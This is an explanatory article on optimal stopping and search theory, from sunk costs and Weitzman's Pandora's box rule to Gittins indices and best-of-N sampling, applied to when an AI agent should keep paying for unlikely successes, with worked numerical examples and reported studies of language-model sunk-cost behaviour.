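# Decision rules for when an AI agent should continue costly pursuit of unlikely payoffs

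## The choice between another attempt and stopping

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, spending computing power, money or time. Some of its searches are unlikely to succeed, such as looking for a proof that nobody has found or a bug that may not be in the code. After each failed attempt, the agent has to choose between trying again and stopping.

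Mathematicians study this choice as optimal stopping. American Scientist's *Knowing When to Stop* (2009) traces the subject to 1875, when Arthur Cayley found the best stopping strategy for a buyer of lottery tickets. Abraham Wald and others developed it during the Second World War for military and industrial decisions. In 1952, according to the textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, Snell separated the theory from statistics, so that it covers any random process that a decision-maker can observe and choose to stop observing.

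### A 1% chance of 1,500

Suppose an agent can spend 10 units on an attempt that has a 1% chance of winning a prize of 1,500 of the same units, which could be dollars or anything else. If the attempt fails, the agent can try again on the same terms. If it succeeds, the agent collects the prize and the pursuit ends.

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Here that is 0.01 × 1,500 + 0.99 × 0, or 15. After the cost of 10, the agent gains 5 per attempt on average. Each attempt has a 99% chance of losing 10 and a 1% chance of gaining 1,490. Ranking choices by this average is an assumption, though a fairly harmless one at these stakes.

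The agent also needs to know its fallback, which is whatever it keeps, or can take, if it stops now. In this example, the fallback is zero. A stopping rule specifies whether to continue or stop after every possible history of attempts. The rule can use only what the agent has already seen, so an agent that can see its balance can follow "stop just before the money runs out on a losing streak", but it can't follow "stop just before the next failure". The formal definition in *Optimal Stopping and Applications* also assigns one reward to never starting and another to never stopping. If every attempt costs something and the agent fails forever, the reward for never stopping is minus infinity.

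The simplest stopping rule worth having is the one-step rule. Under it, the agent compares stopping now with making exactly one more attempt and then stopping. With a fallback of zero, it continues if

probability of success × prize > cost of the attempt.

Dividing both sides by the probability gives the break-even payoff, the prize at which the expected payoff of one attempt equals its cost. Here it is 10 / 0.01 = 1,000, and the actual prize of 1,500 is well above that. At a probability of 0.1%, the break-even payoff would be 10,000, so the agent should not start.

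A better fallback raises the payoff needed to justify another attempt. Suppose somebody offers the agent 300 to stop, and the offer stays open after a failure but lapses on success. Winning now improves the agent's position by only 1,200, and the break-even payoff rises to 1,300. At an offer of 500, the agent would be indifferent between trying again and stopping, so 500 is the gamble's reservation value. Reservation values are useful when an agent has to choose among several gambles.

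### Why past spending drops out

Suppose the first 200 attempts all fail. The chance of that is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the agent has been unlucky, but not extremely so. It has now spent 2,000 in pursuit of 1,500. Even if attempt 201 succeeds, the agent will finish 510 behind.

The agent should still make attempt 201, provided the odds are unchanged. Stopping now leaves it down 2,000, while trying once more and then stopping leaves it down 1,995 on average. That difference of 5 is the same expected gain that justified the first attempt. The 2,000 is what economists call a sunk cost, and it is in both figures because the agent cannot get it back either way.

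*Applications. Markov Models*, a later chapter of the same textbook, makes the point with a house seller who pays a fixed amount to see each offer. Once she turns an offer down, she can recover neither the offer nor the money, and she faces the same problem as on the first day. Bellman (1954) stated the general version in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* and called it the principle of optimality: whatever the earlier decisions were, the remaining ones must be the best available from the current state.

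Capping total spending at the value of the prize, which here means quitting after 150 failures, lowers the expected value of the pursuit from 500 to about 389. An agent that keeps going until it succeeds needs 100 attempts on average, spending an average of 1,000 to collect 1,500, so the pursuit has an expected value of 500. Continuing has that same expected value after any run of failures. The agent has about a 22% chance of reaching the cap, and quitting there forgoes an expected 500.

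The 200 failures are a reason to doubt the 1% estimate, which is a decent argument for the cap. But they matter here only as evidence about the odds, so the argument would be just as strong if the attempts had used no resources. How much the failures should lower the estimated chance of success is a separate question.

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that people often have good reason to let past spending influence them, because it can carry information, affect a reputation, or leave less money or time for what comes next. This is consistent with Bellman's principle, since in each case the spending has changed the present state. *Mnemonomics* adds a case that seems relevant to software working from a shortened log of its own history. A decision-maker who has forgotten why a project began can treat a large past investment as a sign that the reasons were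 good. In the paper's experiment, subjects playing a simple version of this model were at first less eager to finish projects with high sunk costs, but the effect reversed when the experimenters restricted their memory.

People also respond to sunk costs when no such reason is apparent. For *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) had a university theatre randomly assign season-ticket buyers to pay the full price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discount groups, even though all the buyers had the same choice of evenings once they had paid. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

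In their better-known experiment, Arkes and Blumer asked students whether an airline should finish a radar-evading plane after a rival had brought out a superior one. When 90% of a 10 million budget had been spent, 41 of 48 students would spend the rest. When the plane was only a proposal costing one million, 10 of 60 would fund it. This comparison is less clean than the theatre one, because a final million that completes a 10 million plane buys more than a million spent from scratch. When they raised the proposal to 10 million, 10 of 60 again would fund it, but the remaining cost was then ten times higher than for the nearly finished plane.

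In the same scenario, students who read that the money had already been spent estimated the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 among the other students. This finding may matter more for stopping rules, because an agent could follow the one-step rule and still commit the sunk cost fallacy if its past spending had inflated its estimate of the probability of success.

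Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for the sunk cost effect, using textbook scenarios and invented business projects. The effect never appeared, although language models learn from human writing and might be expected to share it. In people, a prior investment raises the rate of continuing by about 35 percentage points. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, had OpenAI's o4-mini play a finance executive who funds one of two company divisions, sees the results, and then divides a further $20 million between them. After bad results, the model gave the division it had chosen only $4.65 million on average, slightly less than when a predecessor had made the choice. People in the original version of this experiment gave more when they had made the choice themselves.

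The model did not behave this well in every setting. When Barkett and colleagues had two copies of it decide jointly as peers, they escalated in 99.2% of runs, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other advised. In another variant, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, and it gave that division 69% of the money on average. That result is hard to attribute to sunk costs alone, because the executive held stock options tied to the division, which are a forward-looking reason to fund it.

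Tasks with many steps may also be harder than a written scenario with one decision. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes a game in which players collect animals to fill nets and can switch goals when better offers appear. People stayed with a goal long after it had stopped being the best one, and GPT-5 stayed even longer. Once it switched, GPT-5 chose as well as people did, but it filled fewer nets.

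### The value of continuing

The one-step rule looks a single attempt ahead. To look all the way ahead, an agent needs an equation that contains itself. In words: the value of the present situation is the larger of the fallback and the expected value of continuing, net of cost. In symbols:

V(s) = max{ F(s), −c + β × E[V(s′)] }

Here s is the state, meaning everything about the present that affects the future. F(s) is the fallback in that state, c is the cost of an attempt, s′ is the state after the attempt, and E is the expected value over the possible results. The factor β accounts for delay and is set to 1 for now. QuantEcon's *Optimal Stopping*, a textbook chapter by two economists, develops the equation in this form, but with a general reward for continuing in place of the cost.

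The second term inside the brackets is the continuation value, which is the worth of making one attempt and then choosing well at every later step, including whether to stop. In QuantEcon's example, a firm that can close and sell its assets for scrap should do so when its continuation value falls below the scrap value. Having the option to close never lowers the firm's value, because the firm can decline to use it.

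For the agent with the 1% gamble, failure leads back to the same state, so the equation becomes

V = max{ 0, −10 + 0.01 × 1,500 + 0.99 × V }

and its solution is V = 500, the figure that came out of counting attempts.

If the number of attempts is limited, the agent can solve the equation backwards from the last one, which is worth 5. With two left, the pursuit is worth 5 plus 99% of 5, or 9.95, because there is a 99% chance that the agent will need the last attempt. With 200 left, it is worth about 433. American Scientist applies the same method to a game in which a player may roll a die up to five times and takes the number showing when she stops. A final roll is worth 3.5 on average, so on the first of two rolls she should stop on a 4 or better. That makes the two-roll game worth 4.25, so on the first of three rolls she should stop only on a 5 or 6. A player with more rolls left can therefore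 hold out for a higher number.

The one-step rule is much easier to compute, but it can make an agent stop too early. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, another chapter of the textbook that covers the house seller, shows that the rule errs only in this direction. If one more attempt followed by stopping beats stopping now, continuing is right, because at least one plan that continues is better. If it does not, stopping can still be wrong. The chapter's smallest example offers 1 for stopping at once, 0 after one step, 2 after two steps and nothing from then on. Under the one-step rule the player takes the 1 and never reaches the 2, and the same problem arises in any project that is worthless when half-finished.

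In what the chapter calls the monotone case, once another attempt is not worth making, no later result can make one worthwhile, so stopping on the one-step rule is safe. If the number of attempts is also limited, the one-step rule is optimal. The 1% gamble is monotone because its odds, cost and prize never change.

The guarantee about continuing also requires that a best stopping rule exists. In some problems one more step always looks worthwhile, so an agent following the one-step rule continues forever and receives nothing. A finite prize and a fixed cost per attempt rule this out, but it can happen when payoffs have no upper limit.

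The discount factor, β, accounts for delay. At an interest rate r per period, β = 1/(1 + r), so a payoff one period away counts for slightly less than the same payoff now. If each attempt takes one period, the prize arrives at the end of that period, and β is 0.99, the break-even payoff rises only slightly, from 1,000 to 1,010. But the value of the whole pursuit falls from 500 to about 244, because most of that value lay many attempts in the future.

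The discount factor β can also represent the probability that the agent gets to continue. In a problem about a burglar deciding when to retire, *Applications. Markov Models* treats β as the probability of not getting caught on the next job. Similarly, if each attempt carries a 1% chance that the user will cancel the task before the result comes in, an agent can set β to 0.99, even if it values later payoffs as much as immediate ones.

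### What an attempt really costs

The cost of an attempt is what the agent gives up by making it, which economists call the opportunity cost. This can be more than the 10 that the agent pays, which is the figure used so far. If the same 10 could go into another task with an expected payoff of 12, the attempt costs 12. The gamble is still the better use of the 10, because its expected payoff is 15, but its break-even payoff rises to 1,200. If the other task has an expected payoff of 16, the agent should drop the gamble, even though the gamble makes money on average.

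The adjustment can also go downwards. Computing time that the agent's owner has already paid for and would otherwise sit idle costs nothing to use, so any real chance of success justifies another attempt.

An attempt can also put later attempts at risk. Bellman's 1954 paper gives the example of two gold mines and one digging machine. Each dig either extracts a fixed share of a mine's gold or breaks the machine beyond repair, which ends digging in both mines. The best policy is to dig wherever the expected gold is largest relative to the chance of a breakdown, which can easily be the mine with less gold. A software agent faces the same problem if a failed attempt could lock its account or corrupt the files it is working on.

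A fixed budget in effect raises the price of every unit spent. Suppose an agent has twenty tasks, each open to a single attempt at a cost of 10, with expected payoffs of 29, 28, 27 and so on down to 10. With unlimited money, it would attempt the first nineteen and be indifferent about the last. With a budget of 100, it can afford only ten, and it should choose those with expected payoffs of 20 or more. Any new attempt would have to replace the weakest of those ten, which has an expected net gain of 10, so the new attempt in effect costs 20 instead of 10. The 1% chance of 1,500 has an expected payoff of only 15, so it is no longer worth attempting. Its break-even payoff has risen from 1,000 to 2,000.

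Past spending can legitimately affect the decision through the added price. The 2,000 spent on failed attempts is irrelevant as a loss, but if it came out of a fixed budget, less is left for everything else, and the added price on each remaining unit may be higher. An agent that looks only at the fee for the next attempt will miss this. If the budget is larger than all the worthwhile uses for it, the added price is zero and the plain rule applies.

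The example is easy because the agent knows that the odds are 1%, that they stay at 1% however often it fails, and that the prize is 1,500. An agent hunting for a bug can usually only guess at its chance of finding one, and each empty search lowers that estimate. It also doesn't usually know whether the damage the bug would have done is trivial or enormous. The example also leaves out any gain from waiting. If the same attempt will cost 1 next month instead of 10, the agent may do better to wait, even though the expected payoff of an attempt today exceeds its cost.

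## The reservation value: the return an option must beat

So far the agent has had one gamble and a fallback, but more often it has several options to try. An agent that wants to speed up a slow program might rewrite the main loop, switch to a faster library, or test an unusual algorithm that will probably be useless, and it will keep only the fastest version. It has to decide which option to try first and when to stop, and the option with the highest expected value can be the wrong one to try first.

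*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solved a simplified version of this choice, called Pandora's problem. An agent faces several closed boxes, each holding an unknown payoff. For each box, the agent knows in advance the fee for opening it, the delay before the contents become known, and the probability of each possible payoff. The payoffs are independent, so the agent learns nothing about the other boxes by opening one. It opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and can stop whenever it likes. It pays for every box it opens but keeps only the best payoff it has found, or its original fallback if that is better. Opening a box is an attempt as defined in the previous section, except that the agent can open each box only once.

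The agent could in principle work backwards from the last box, as the dice player did from the last roll. But it would need a separate calculation for every set of boxes that might still be closed, and 30 boxes have more than a billion such sets. Weitzman showed that the agent needs only one number for each box, which it can calculate without considering the others.

### One number for each box

Imagine that the agent has a single closed box and a fallback of z. If it stops, it gets z. If it opens the box and then stops, it pays the cost c, waits, and gets the payoff x or the fallback z, whichever is larger. It is indifferent between the two when

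z = −c + β × E[max(x, z)]

where β is the discount factor over the delay. The z that solves this equation is the box's reservation value. If there is no delay, β is 1, and subtracting z from both sides gives a simpler form:

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the payoff exceeds z, counting any shortfall as zero. It shrinks as z rises, so only one z can make it equal to the cost. The box is worth opening if the fallback is below that z, but not if it is above.

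Under Weitzman's selection rule, the agent next opens the closed box with the highest reservation value. Under his stopping rule, it stops once the best payoff in hand exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. The agent can therefore set its search order before it starts, and what it finds affects only how many boxes it opens.

The equation makes the same comparison as the one-step rule. In this problem the one-step rule gets the stopping decision right, because the payoff in hand can only rise and the remaining boxes never improve, but it can pick the wrong box to open. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example in which the agent has 10 in hand and can open two boxes, at a cost of 1 each. One has a 50% chance of containing 14, the other has a 20% chance of containing 18, and each is otherwise empty. Opening the 14 box and then stopping is worth 11, and opening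 the 18 box and then stopping is worth 10.6, so the one-step rule picks the 14 box. But the agent can open the other box if the first is empty, which makes starting with the 14 box worth 11.3 and starting with the 18 box worth 11.4. The reservation values are 12 for the 14 box and 13 for the 18 box, so they rank the boxes correctly. The loss here is small, but Scully and Terenin note that it can be arbitrarily large in other examples.

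If β is instead the chance of getting through the attempt safely, as it was for the burglar, Weitzman's equation also reproduces the answer to Bellman's gold-mine problem.

### Alpha and omega

In Weitzman's example, a research department wants a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but would use only one even if both worked. The interest rate is 10% per period.

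| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 20%, otherwise 0 |

Developing alpha alone is worth −15 + 77.5/1.1, or 55.5. Developing omega alone is worth −20 + 48/1.21, or 19.7. Alpha is also cheaper and quicker, its worst result is better, and its results vary less. Weitzman expected most economists and engineers to start with alpha.

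Suppose the department does that. If alpha yields 100, going on to omega is worth

−20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 100)/1.21 = 85.8

which is less than 100, so the department stops. If alpha yields only 55, going on to omega is worth

−20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 55)/1.21 = 56.0

which is slightly more than 55, so it continues. The whole plan is worth

−15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 56.0)/1.1 = 55.9

Now suppose the department starts with omega. If omega yields 240, it stops. If omega yields nothing, it develops alpha, which is worth 55.5 at that point. This plan is worth

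−20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 55.5)/1.21 = 56.3

So omega should go first. Comparing reservation values gives the same answer with less work. Alpha's reservation value is the solution to z = −15 + (50 + 0.5z)/1.1, which is 55.8, and omega's is the solution to z = −20 + (48 + 0.8z)/1.21, which is 58.0.

The reason is easier to see without the delays. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) works through that version, in which the reservation values are 70 for alpha and 140 for omega. The best plan, which starts with omega, is worth 78, while starting with alpha is worth 75. A department that starts with alpha will go on to omega whatever it finds, because even with 100 in hand, a 20% chance of 240 justifies spending another 20. It therefore always pays for both technologies. A department that starts with omega, the long shot, ends up with the same savings either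 way, but 20% of the time it gets 240 at once and never pays the 15 for alpha. Starting with omega is therefore worth 3 more on average, which is 20% of 15, because its success can end the search.

When the delays are included again, an agent that gets 100 from alpha should stop. The advantage of starting with omega shrinks to 0.4, or less than 1%, so choosing the wrong order makes little difference here.

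Alpha is the more valuable technology, even though omega should be tried first. Without alpha, the value of the best plan would fall from 56.3 to 19.7, whereas losing omega would lower it only to 55.5. An agent that has to discard an option should therefore not choose it by lowest reservation value, and an agent that can make only one attempt should choose alpha. Weitzman's rule assumes that the agent can keep opening boxes. If it can open only some of them, it must first choose which ones to open, which is hard when there are many, and can then use the rule to order them.

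### Success or nothing

Many searches have only two outcomes. A box pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing, and there is no delay. A payoff of R beats the fallback by R − z, and this happens with probability p, so the equation becomes p × (R − z) = c, and

z = R − c/p

The term c/p is the break-even payoff from the previous section. For the 1% gamble, the formula gives 500 again, which is also the value of pursuing the gamble with unlimited attempts. The two values match because, as Weitzman explains, any box's reservation value equals the expected value of searching an endless supply of boxes just like it.

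The formula can also be written as z = (pR − c)/p, the expected net gain divided by the probability of success. So if two boxes have the same expected net gain, the agent should first open the one less likely to succeed. For example, the 1% gamble and a box that costs 10 and has a 50% chance of paying 30 both have an expected net gain of 5, but their reservation values are 500 and 10. Starting with the 1% gamble is worth 9.95, and starting with the other box is worth 9.85. The difference of 0.10 again comes from a saved fee, because the agent has a 1% chance of winning the gamble and not needing to spend 10 on the other box.

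A long shot should go first only when a larger prize or a lower cost makes up for its lower odds. If all the boxes hold the same prize, the formula ranks them by probability of success per unit of cost. Suppose an agent has two independent routes to the same proof, one with a 10% chance of success at a cost of 50 and the other with a 1% chance at a cost of 4. It should start with the 1% route, which offers a 0.25% chance per unit of cost, compared with 0.2% for the other. If both routes cost the same, it should start with the more likely one.

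Payoffs below an option's reservation value do not affect the search order. In the version without delays, replacing alpha's lower result of 55 with 0 leaves its reservation value at 70, because neither 55 nor 0 beats 70. The value of the whole search falls from 78 to 56, but the agent still tries omega before alpha. A poor result never ends the search, so it makes no difference whether the agent gets it early or late.

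Small changes at the upper end of the payoff distribution can greatly change the reservation value. Halving the probability of success while doubling the prize leaves the expected payoff unchanged but doubles the reservation value. At a cost of 10, a 0.5% chance of 3,000 has a reservation value of 1,000, up from 500 for a 1% chance of 1,500. Repeating the change can raise the reservation value without limit. If the average payoff is infinite, no finite reservation value exists, which is one difficulty with unbounded payoffs.

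This is a problem for an agent that has to estimate its own odds, because it usually knows least about rare large payoffs. If the 1% chance is really 0.7%, the reservation value is 71 instead of 500. At 0.6% it is negative, and the box is not worth opening even with a fallback of zero. An agent that overestimates its long shots will try them first, and following Weitzman's rule exactly does not protect it from this.

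### Why the rule works

Weitzman's proof supposes that the agent doesn't open the box with the highest reservation value first, and shows that moving that box to the front would do better. The algebra is long, but *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl, 2016) gives a shorter argument for the case without delays, using an idea from options trading.

Suppose an investor offers to pay the cost of opening a box. In return, if the agent ends up keeping that box, the investor receives any part of its payoff x above the reservation value z. This is a fair bargain because z is the value at which the average excess, E[max(x − z, 0)], equals the cost. The agent now opens boxes for free, but it receives only the smaller of x and z from any box it keeps. Kleinberg and colleagues call this amount the covered call value, but this section uses "capped payoff".

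Without the investor, the agent would have earned its capped payoff plus the investor's profit. The investor can at best break even on average, and loses money if the agent finds a payoff above the cap but leaves it in the box. The agent can keep only one box. So no search method can earn more, on average, than the highest capped payoff among all the boxes.

An agent following Weitzman's rule earns exactly that amount. It opens boxes in descending order of their caps, so any payoff above its own box's cap is also above every remaining cap. The agent therefore stops and takes it, and the investor breaks even. The box the agent keeps also has the highest capped payoff. Any box still closed has a cap no higher than the payoff in hand and no higher than the cap of the box it came from. A similar argument covers the opened boxes that the agent passed over.

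Beyhaghi and Cai calculate the value of the best plan for alpha and omega without delays. Alpha's capped payoff is 55 or 70 with equal probability, and omega's is 140 with probability 20% and otherwise 0. The best plan's value is the expected value of the higher capped payoff, which is 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78.

The argument relies on two conditions that real searches often violate. The agent must open a box before taking the box. Its decision to open a box must also carry no information about the contents, since otherwise the investor's terms would not be fair.

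### Options that pay and teach more than once

A box reveals a single payoff, but an agent can use a data source or a search heuristic repeatedly, and each use brings a payoff and some evidence about the next one. Statisticians call the choice among several such options the multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine. John Gittins solved it in the 1970s, when it had a reputation for being unsolvable. Scully and Terenin retell a story in which an eminent researcher, asked to imagine that somebody has solved the problem, replies that it is "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

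His solution, like Weitzman's, assigns each option a number that depends on that option alone. *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning and Labor Market* (Heckman, 2021) reproduces an explanation by the mathematician Peter Whittle. In it, the agent can take a fixed retirement payment, M, now or at any later time, but taking it means giving up the option for good. The agent retires at once if M is large and carries on if M is small. The Gittins index is the M at which retiring now and carrying on are equally good. Because the offer stays open, the agent can use the option for a while, observe the results, and retire later for the same amount.

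Suppose a new data source has a 10% chance of being good, in which case it yields 10 a day forever. Otherwise it yields nothing. One day's use is enough to find out which, and the daily discount factor is 0.9. A source known to be good is worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100. With a 90% chance, the agent learns that the source is useless and retires the next day, when M is worth 0.9M in today's terms. It is indifferent when

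M = 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.9M

which gives an M of about 52.6. That is equivalent to a guaranteed 5.26 a day. So the agent should try the new source before settling for one that reliably yields 5 a day, even though the new source's expected yield on the first day is only 1. Most of its index comes from the agent's freedom to drop it after a bad day.

The daily figure can also be calculated directly, as the expected discounted payoff up to the moment of quitting divided by the expected discounted time up to that moment, under the stopping rule that makes this ratio largest. Here the best rule is to quit after one bad day, and the ratio is 10/1.9, or 5.26 again.

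With several options, the agent should always use the one with the highest current index, updating that index after each use. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* compares two drugs for which doctors have different amounts of trial data. The drug with less data has the lower estimated success rate but the higher index, 0.5163 against 0.5156, so the next patient should get it. A few good results could still raise its estimate considerably, and a few bad ones would do little harm because the doctors could switch to the other drug.

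The box problem is a special case. A closed box's index is its reservation value, and an opened box's index is the payoff inside. Weitzman's two rules, which he reached independently, therefore reduce to always choosing the highest index. Whittle's account also covers options whose prospects can only get worse with use. Their index depends only on the current payoff, and the one-step rule is enough.

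Gittins's theorem requires that the agent use one option at a time, that the options be independent, and that an option not change while unused. The last condition fails if a data source goes out of date while the agent is using another option, or if a rival may fix the bug first. The theorem also fails if switching between options has a cost.

### When one number is not enough

Weitzman warned that his rule "does not readily generalize". It assumes, for example, that the agent makes one attempt at a time. If the agent had to make all its attempts at the 1% gamble simultaneously, and could collect only one prize, its best choice would be 41 attempts, with an expected value of about 97. Making them one at a time has an expected value of 500, because the agent can stop as soon as one succeeds. Kleinberg and colleagues construct an auction with similar long shots in which requiring all bidders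 to decide simultaneously destroys almost all the value. An agent facing a deadline may still have to run attempts in parallel, but it should account for the value it loses by being unable to stop early.

Correlated boxes cause a different problem. Suppose a prize of 100 is certainly in one of ten boxes, with equal probability, and each costs 15 to open. Taken alone, each box has an expected payoff of 10. Its reservation value is 100 − 150, or −50, so an agent following Weitzman's rule would not start. But each empty box raises the chance that the next one holds the prize. An agent that keeps going until it finds the prize opens 5.5 boxes on average, at a cost of 82.5, for an average net gain of 17.5.

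Auster and Che (2026), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, work out how the rule changes when at most one box contains a prize. The agent should still open boxes in order of probability per unit of cost, but it should now decide when to stop block by block, where a block is a set of boxes with the same ratio. It should either skip a block or search it until it finds the prize or has opened every box in it. To decide, it must weigh the cost of the whole block against the chance of finding the prize there and the value of what it could do next.

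Other kinds of correlation have no comparably simple answer. Boxes are also correlated when they share an unknown payoff distribution, because opening one changes the estimate for the rest. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, the agent should first open a box that is informative about many others, but he saw no simple rule for doing so. Beyhaghi and Cai describe partial results. When the aim is to minimise the price paid plus the cost of searching, a modified version of Weitzman's rule comes within a constant factor of the best plan that fixes its order in advance, but no efficient method can guarantee this when the aim is to maximise payoff minus cost.

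The rule can also fail when the agent may take a box without opening it, as when a programmer ships a patch without running an expensive test. Doval (2018), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, uses the example of a student choosing among schools that have admitted her. A visit to any school costs 0.25. School A will turn out to be worth 1, 2 or 5 to her, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Its reservation value is 4. Doval adds a second number, the backup value, which is the fallback at which the student is indifferent between visiting the school and accepting it unseen. It solves

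c = E[max(b − x, 0)]

and for school A it is 2. If A is her only offer, she should accept it unseen when her fallback is below 2, visit it when her fallback is between 2 and 4, and forget about it when her fallback is above 4. A visit is a waste when it is unlikely to change her mind.

With two schools, the option to accept one unseen can even change the best order of visits. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability, and its reservation value of 2.5 is below A's, so under Weitzman's rule the student visits A first. That plan is worth 2.56 if her fallback is zero. But if she visits B first and finds that it is worth 0, she can accept A unseen and save the cost of a visit, which raises the plan's value to 2.63. When Doval adds a third school, the student visits it first, and what she finds there determines whether she visits A or B next, so no fixed ranking of the schools can reproduce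 her plan.

Doval identifies cases in which Weitzman's order remains optimal until the last box, for example when the boxes all cost the same to open, have the same average payoff, and differ only in how widely their payoffs spread. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast way to solve every case exactly. To approximate the optimum, Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in an earlier paper with the same main title, proposed that the agent commit in advance to which boxes it will never open, and showed that it needs to rule out at most one. The agent treats that box as a sure payoff equal to its average and applies Weitzman's rule to the others. With n boxes there are only n + 1 such plans to compare, including the plan that rules out no box. The 2022 paper proves that the best of them always earns at least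 80% of the optimum.

An agent can sometimes inspect an option partially before committing to a full inspection. *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections* (Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik, 2025) describes a large supply of boxes that each cost 100 to open and have a 50% chance of containing 110. Opening one at random loses 45 on average. Suppose a cheap scan reveals whether a box contains the prize, although the agent must still pay 100 to collect it. The agent needs two scans on average to find a prize, which then yields a profit of 10 minus the cost of the scans, so the search is now worth starting. For a software agent, the scan could be a quick test that rules out most bad candidates before an expensive run.

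If the scan is compulsory, Weitzman's rule still works, with a new reservation value at each stage. If it is optional, the best action can depend on what the agent already has. In another example from Aouad and colleagues, a job candidate has a 1% chance of being exceptional and worth 2, and is otherwise worth between 0 and 1. A full interview costs 1/3 and a short screening costs 1/300. An employer with no other candidate should go straight to the full interview, since it will need one anyway. An employer who already has a candidate worth 1 should screen first, and pay for the interview only if the screening shows that the new candidate is exceptional.

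Aouad and colleagues replace the single reservation value with three kinds of threshold, for opening a box fully, for scanning it, and for choosing between the two. The agent still has an exact stopping rule, which is to stop when its best payoff so far is at least as high as every threshold for opening or scanning. If the highest threshold is for a full opening, the agent should open that box. If it is for a scan, no simple rule is always right, and the problem as a whole is NP-hard. In the paper's simulations, these results still identified the best action in more than 92% of situations on average. Plans that fix in advance whether the first look at each box will be full or partial also came very close to the optimum. These findings seem to support Weitzman's guess, which he admitted might be wishful thinking, that something like his rule would remain useful in harder problems of this kind.

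All these variants assume that the agent knows the odds. Auster and Che instead consider an agent that knows the prize's size and each box's cost, but has no idea how likely any box is to contain the prize. Their agent minimises its maximum regret, the largest possible gap between its result and that of somebody who knew the contents all along. With a prize R and a single box that costs c to open, it should open the box with probability (R − c)/R. For a prize of 1,500, that is about 99% at a cost of 10 and 33% at a cost of 1,000. Choosing at random limits the regret both from opening an empty box and from passing up a full one.

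With several boxes, the agent groups those with similar costs and starts with the lowest-cost group. It may stop between groups, but once it starts a group, it searches its boxes in random order until it finds the prize or has searched them all. Adding more boxes makes the agent less willing to start if they cost at least as much as the lowest-cost existing box. With enough boxes of nearly equal cost, it almost never starts, because it is likely to search the wrong ones first.

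An agent following Weitzman's rule is never worse off with more options, since it can ignore the extra ones. Auster and Che point out that people often choose nothing when they face too many similar products, so their model may describe shoppers better than it suits software agents. An agent that has made similar searches before usually has some evidence about the odds, and it would have to ignore that evidence to minimise regret over every possible distribution.

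## Stopping when the range of possible payoffs is unknown

To calculate a reservation value, an agent needs the probability of every possible payoff. An agent that samples answers from a language model one at a time usually knows only the payoffs it has already seen. If it treated those as the whole distribution, it would always stop after the first attempt, because no payoff in the sample exceeds the best one so far and the estimated gain from continuing would be zero.

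The agent therefore has to make assumptions about payoffs it has not seen. Rare large payoffs are the hardest to allow for, because the reservation value depends heavily on them and small samples tend to miss them. In the 1% gamble, for example, an agent has about a 60% chance of seeing no payoff in its first 50 attempts.

### Choosing by rank alone

In the secretary problem, the agent knows nothing about the size of payoffs. An employer wants to hire the single best applicant from a known number of them. She interviews them in random order and learns only how each one ranks against the earlier ones. She must accept or reject each applicant on the spot and cannot call anyone back.

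Her best strategy is to reject roughly the first 37% and then accept the first applicant who is better than all of those. To see why, suppose she rejects the first fraction x of a long list, and the best applicant comes later, a fraction t of the way through. She reaches that applicant only if the best of the earlier applicants was in the initial group, which has probability x/t. Averaging over all positions gives a success probability of x × ln(1/x). This is highest when x is 1/e, or about 37%, where it also equals 1/e. The result is nearly the same for 100 applicants as for 100 million. With ten applicants, she should reject the first three, and she succeeds 39.9% of the time.

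The 37% rule works for any distribution of payoffs, but few software agents meet its other conditions. An agent can usually save earlier results and return to them. If attempts used no resources, it would examine every candidate and keep the best, so when it stops should depend on the resources each attempt uses, which the secretary problem leaves out. An agent also rarely knows how many candidates there will be, and the second best is usually good enough. In the secretary problem, if the applicants' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the employer wants a high value on average, she should start accepting after about 10 applicants out of 100 instead of 37. The 37% rule might suit an agent that collects price quotes that expire immediately, if only the best quote is useful.

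### An upper bound on the reservation value

Developers often improve a language model's output by best-of-N sampling. The model writes N answers to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The reward model is a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Using the same N for every prompt wastes computation when a good answer comes early.

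*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each answer as one of Weitzman's boxes. All the boxes have the same known cost and the same unknown payoff distribution. If the agent knew the distribution, it would generate answers until one reached the reservation value. Since it doesn't, the algorithm uses the answers so far to calculate an upper confidence bound, which the true reservation value is unlikely to exceed. It stops when the best answer reaches that bound, and otherwise generates another answer and recalculates.

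The bound is deliberately high because an agent that underestimates the reservation value stops and never sees the answers that would have corrected its estimate. If it overestimates the value, it generates some unnecessary answers, but these bring the estimate down.

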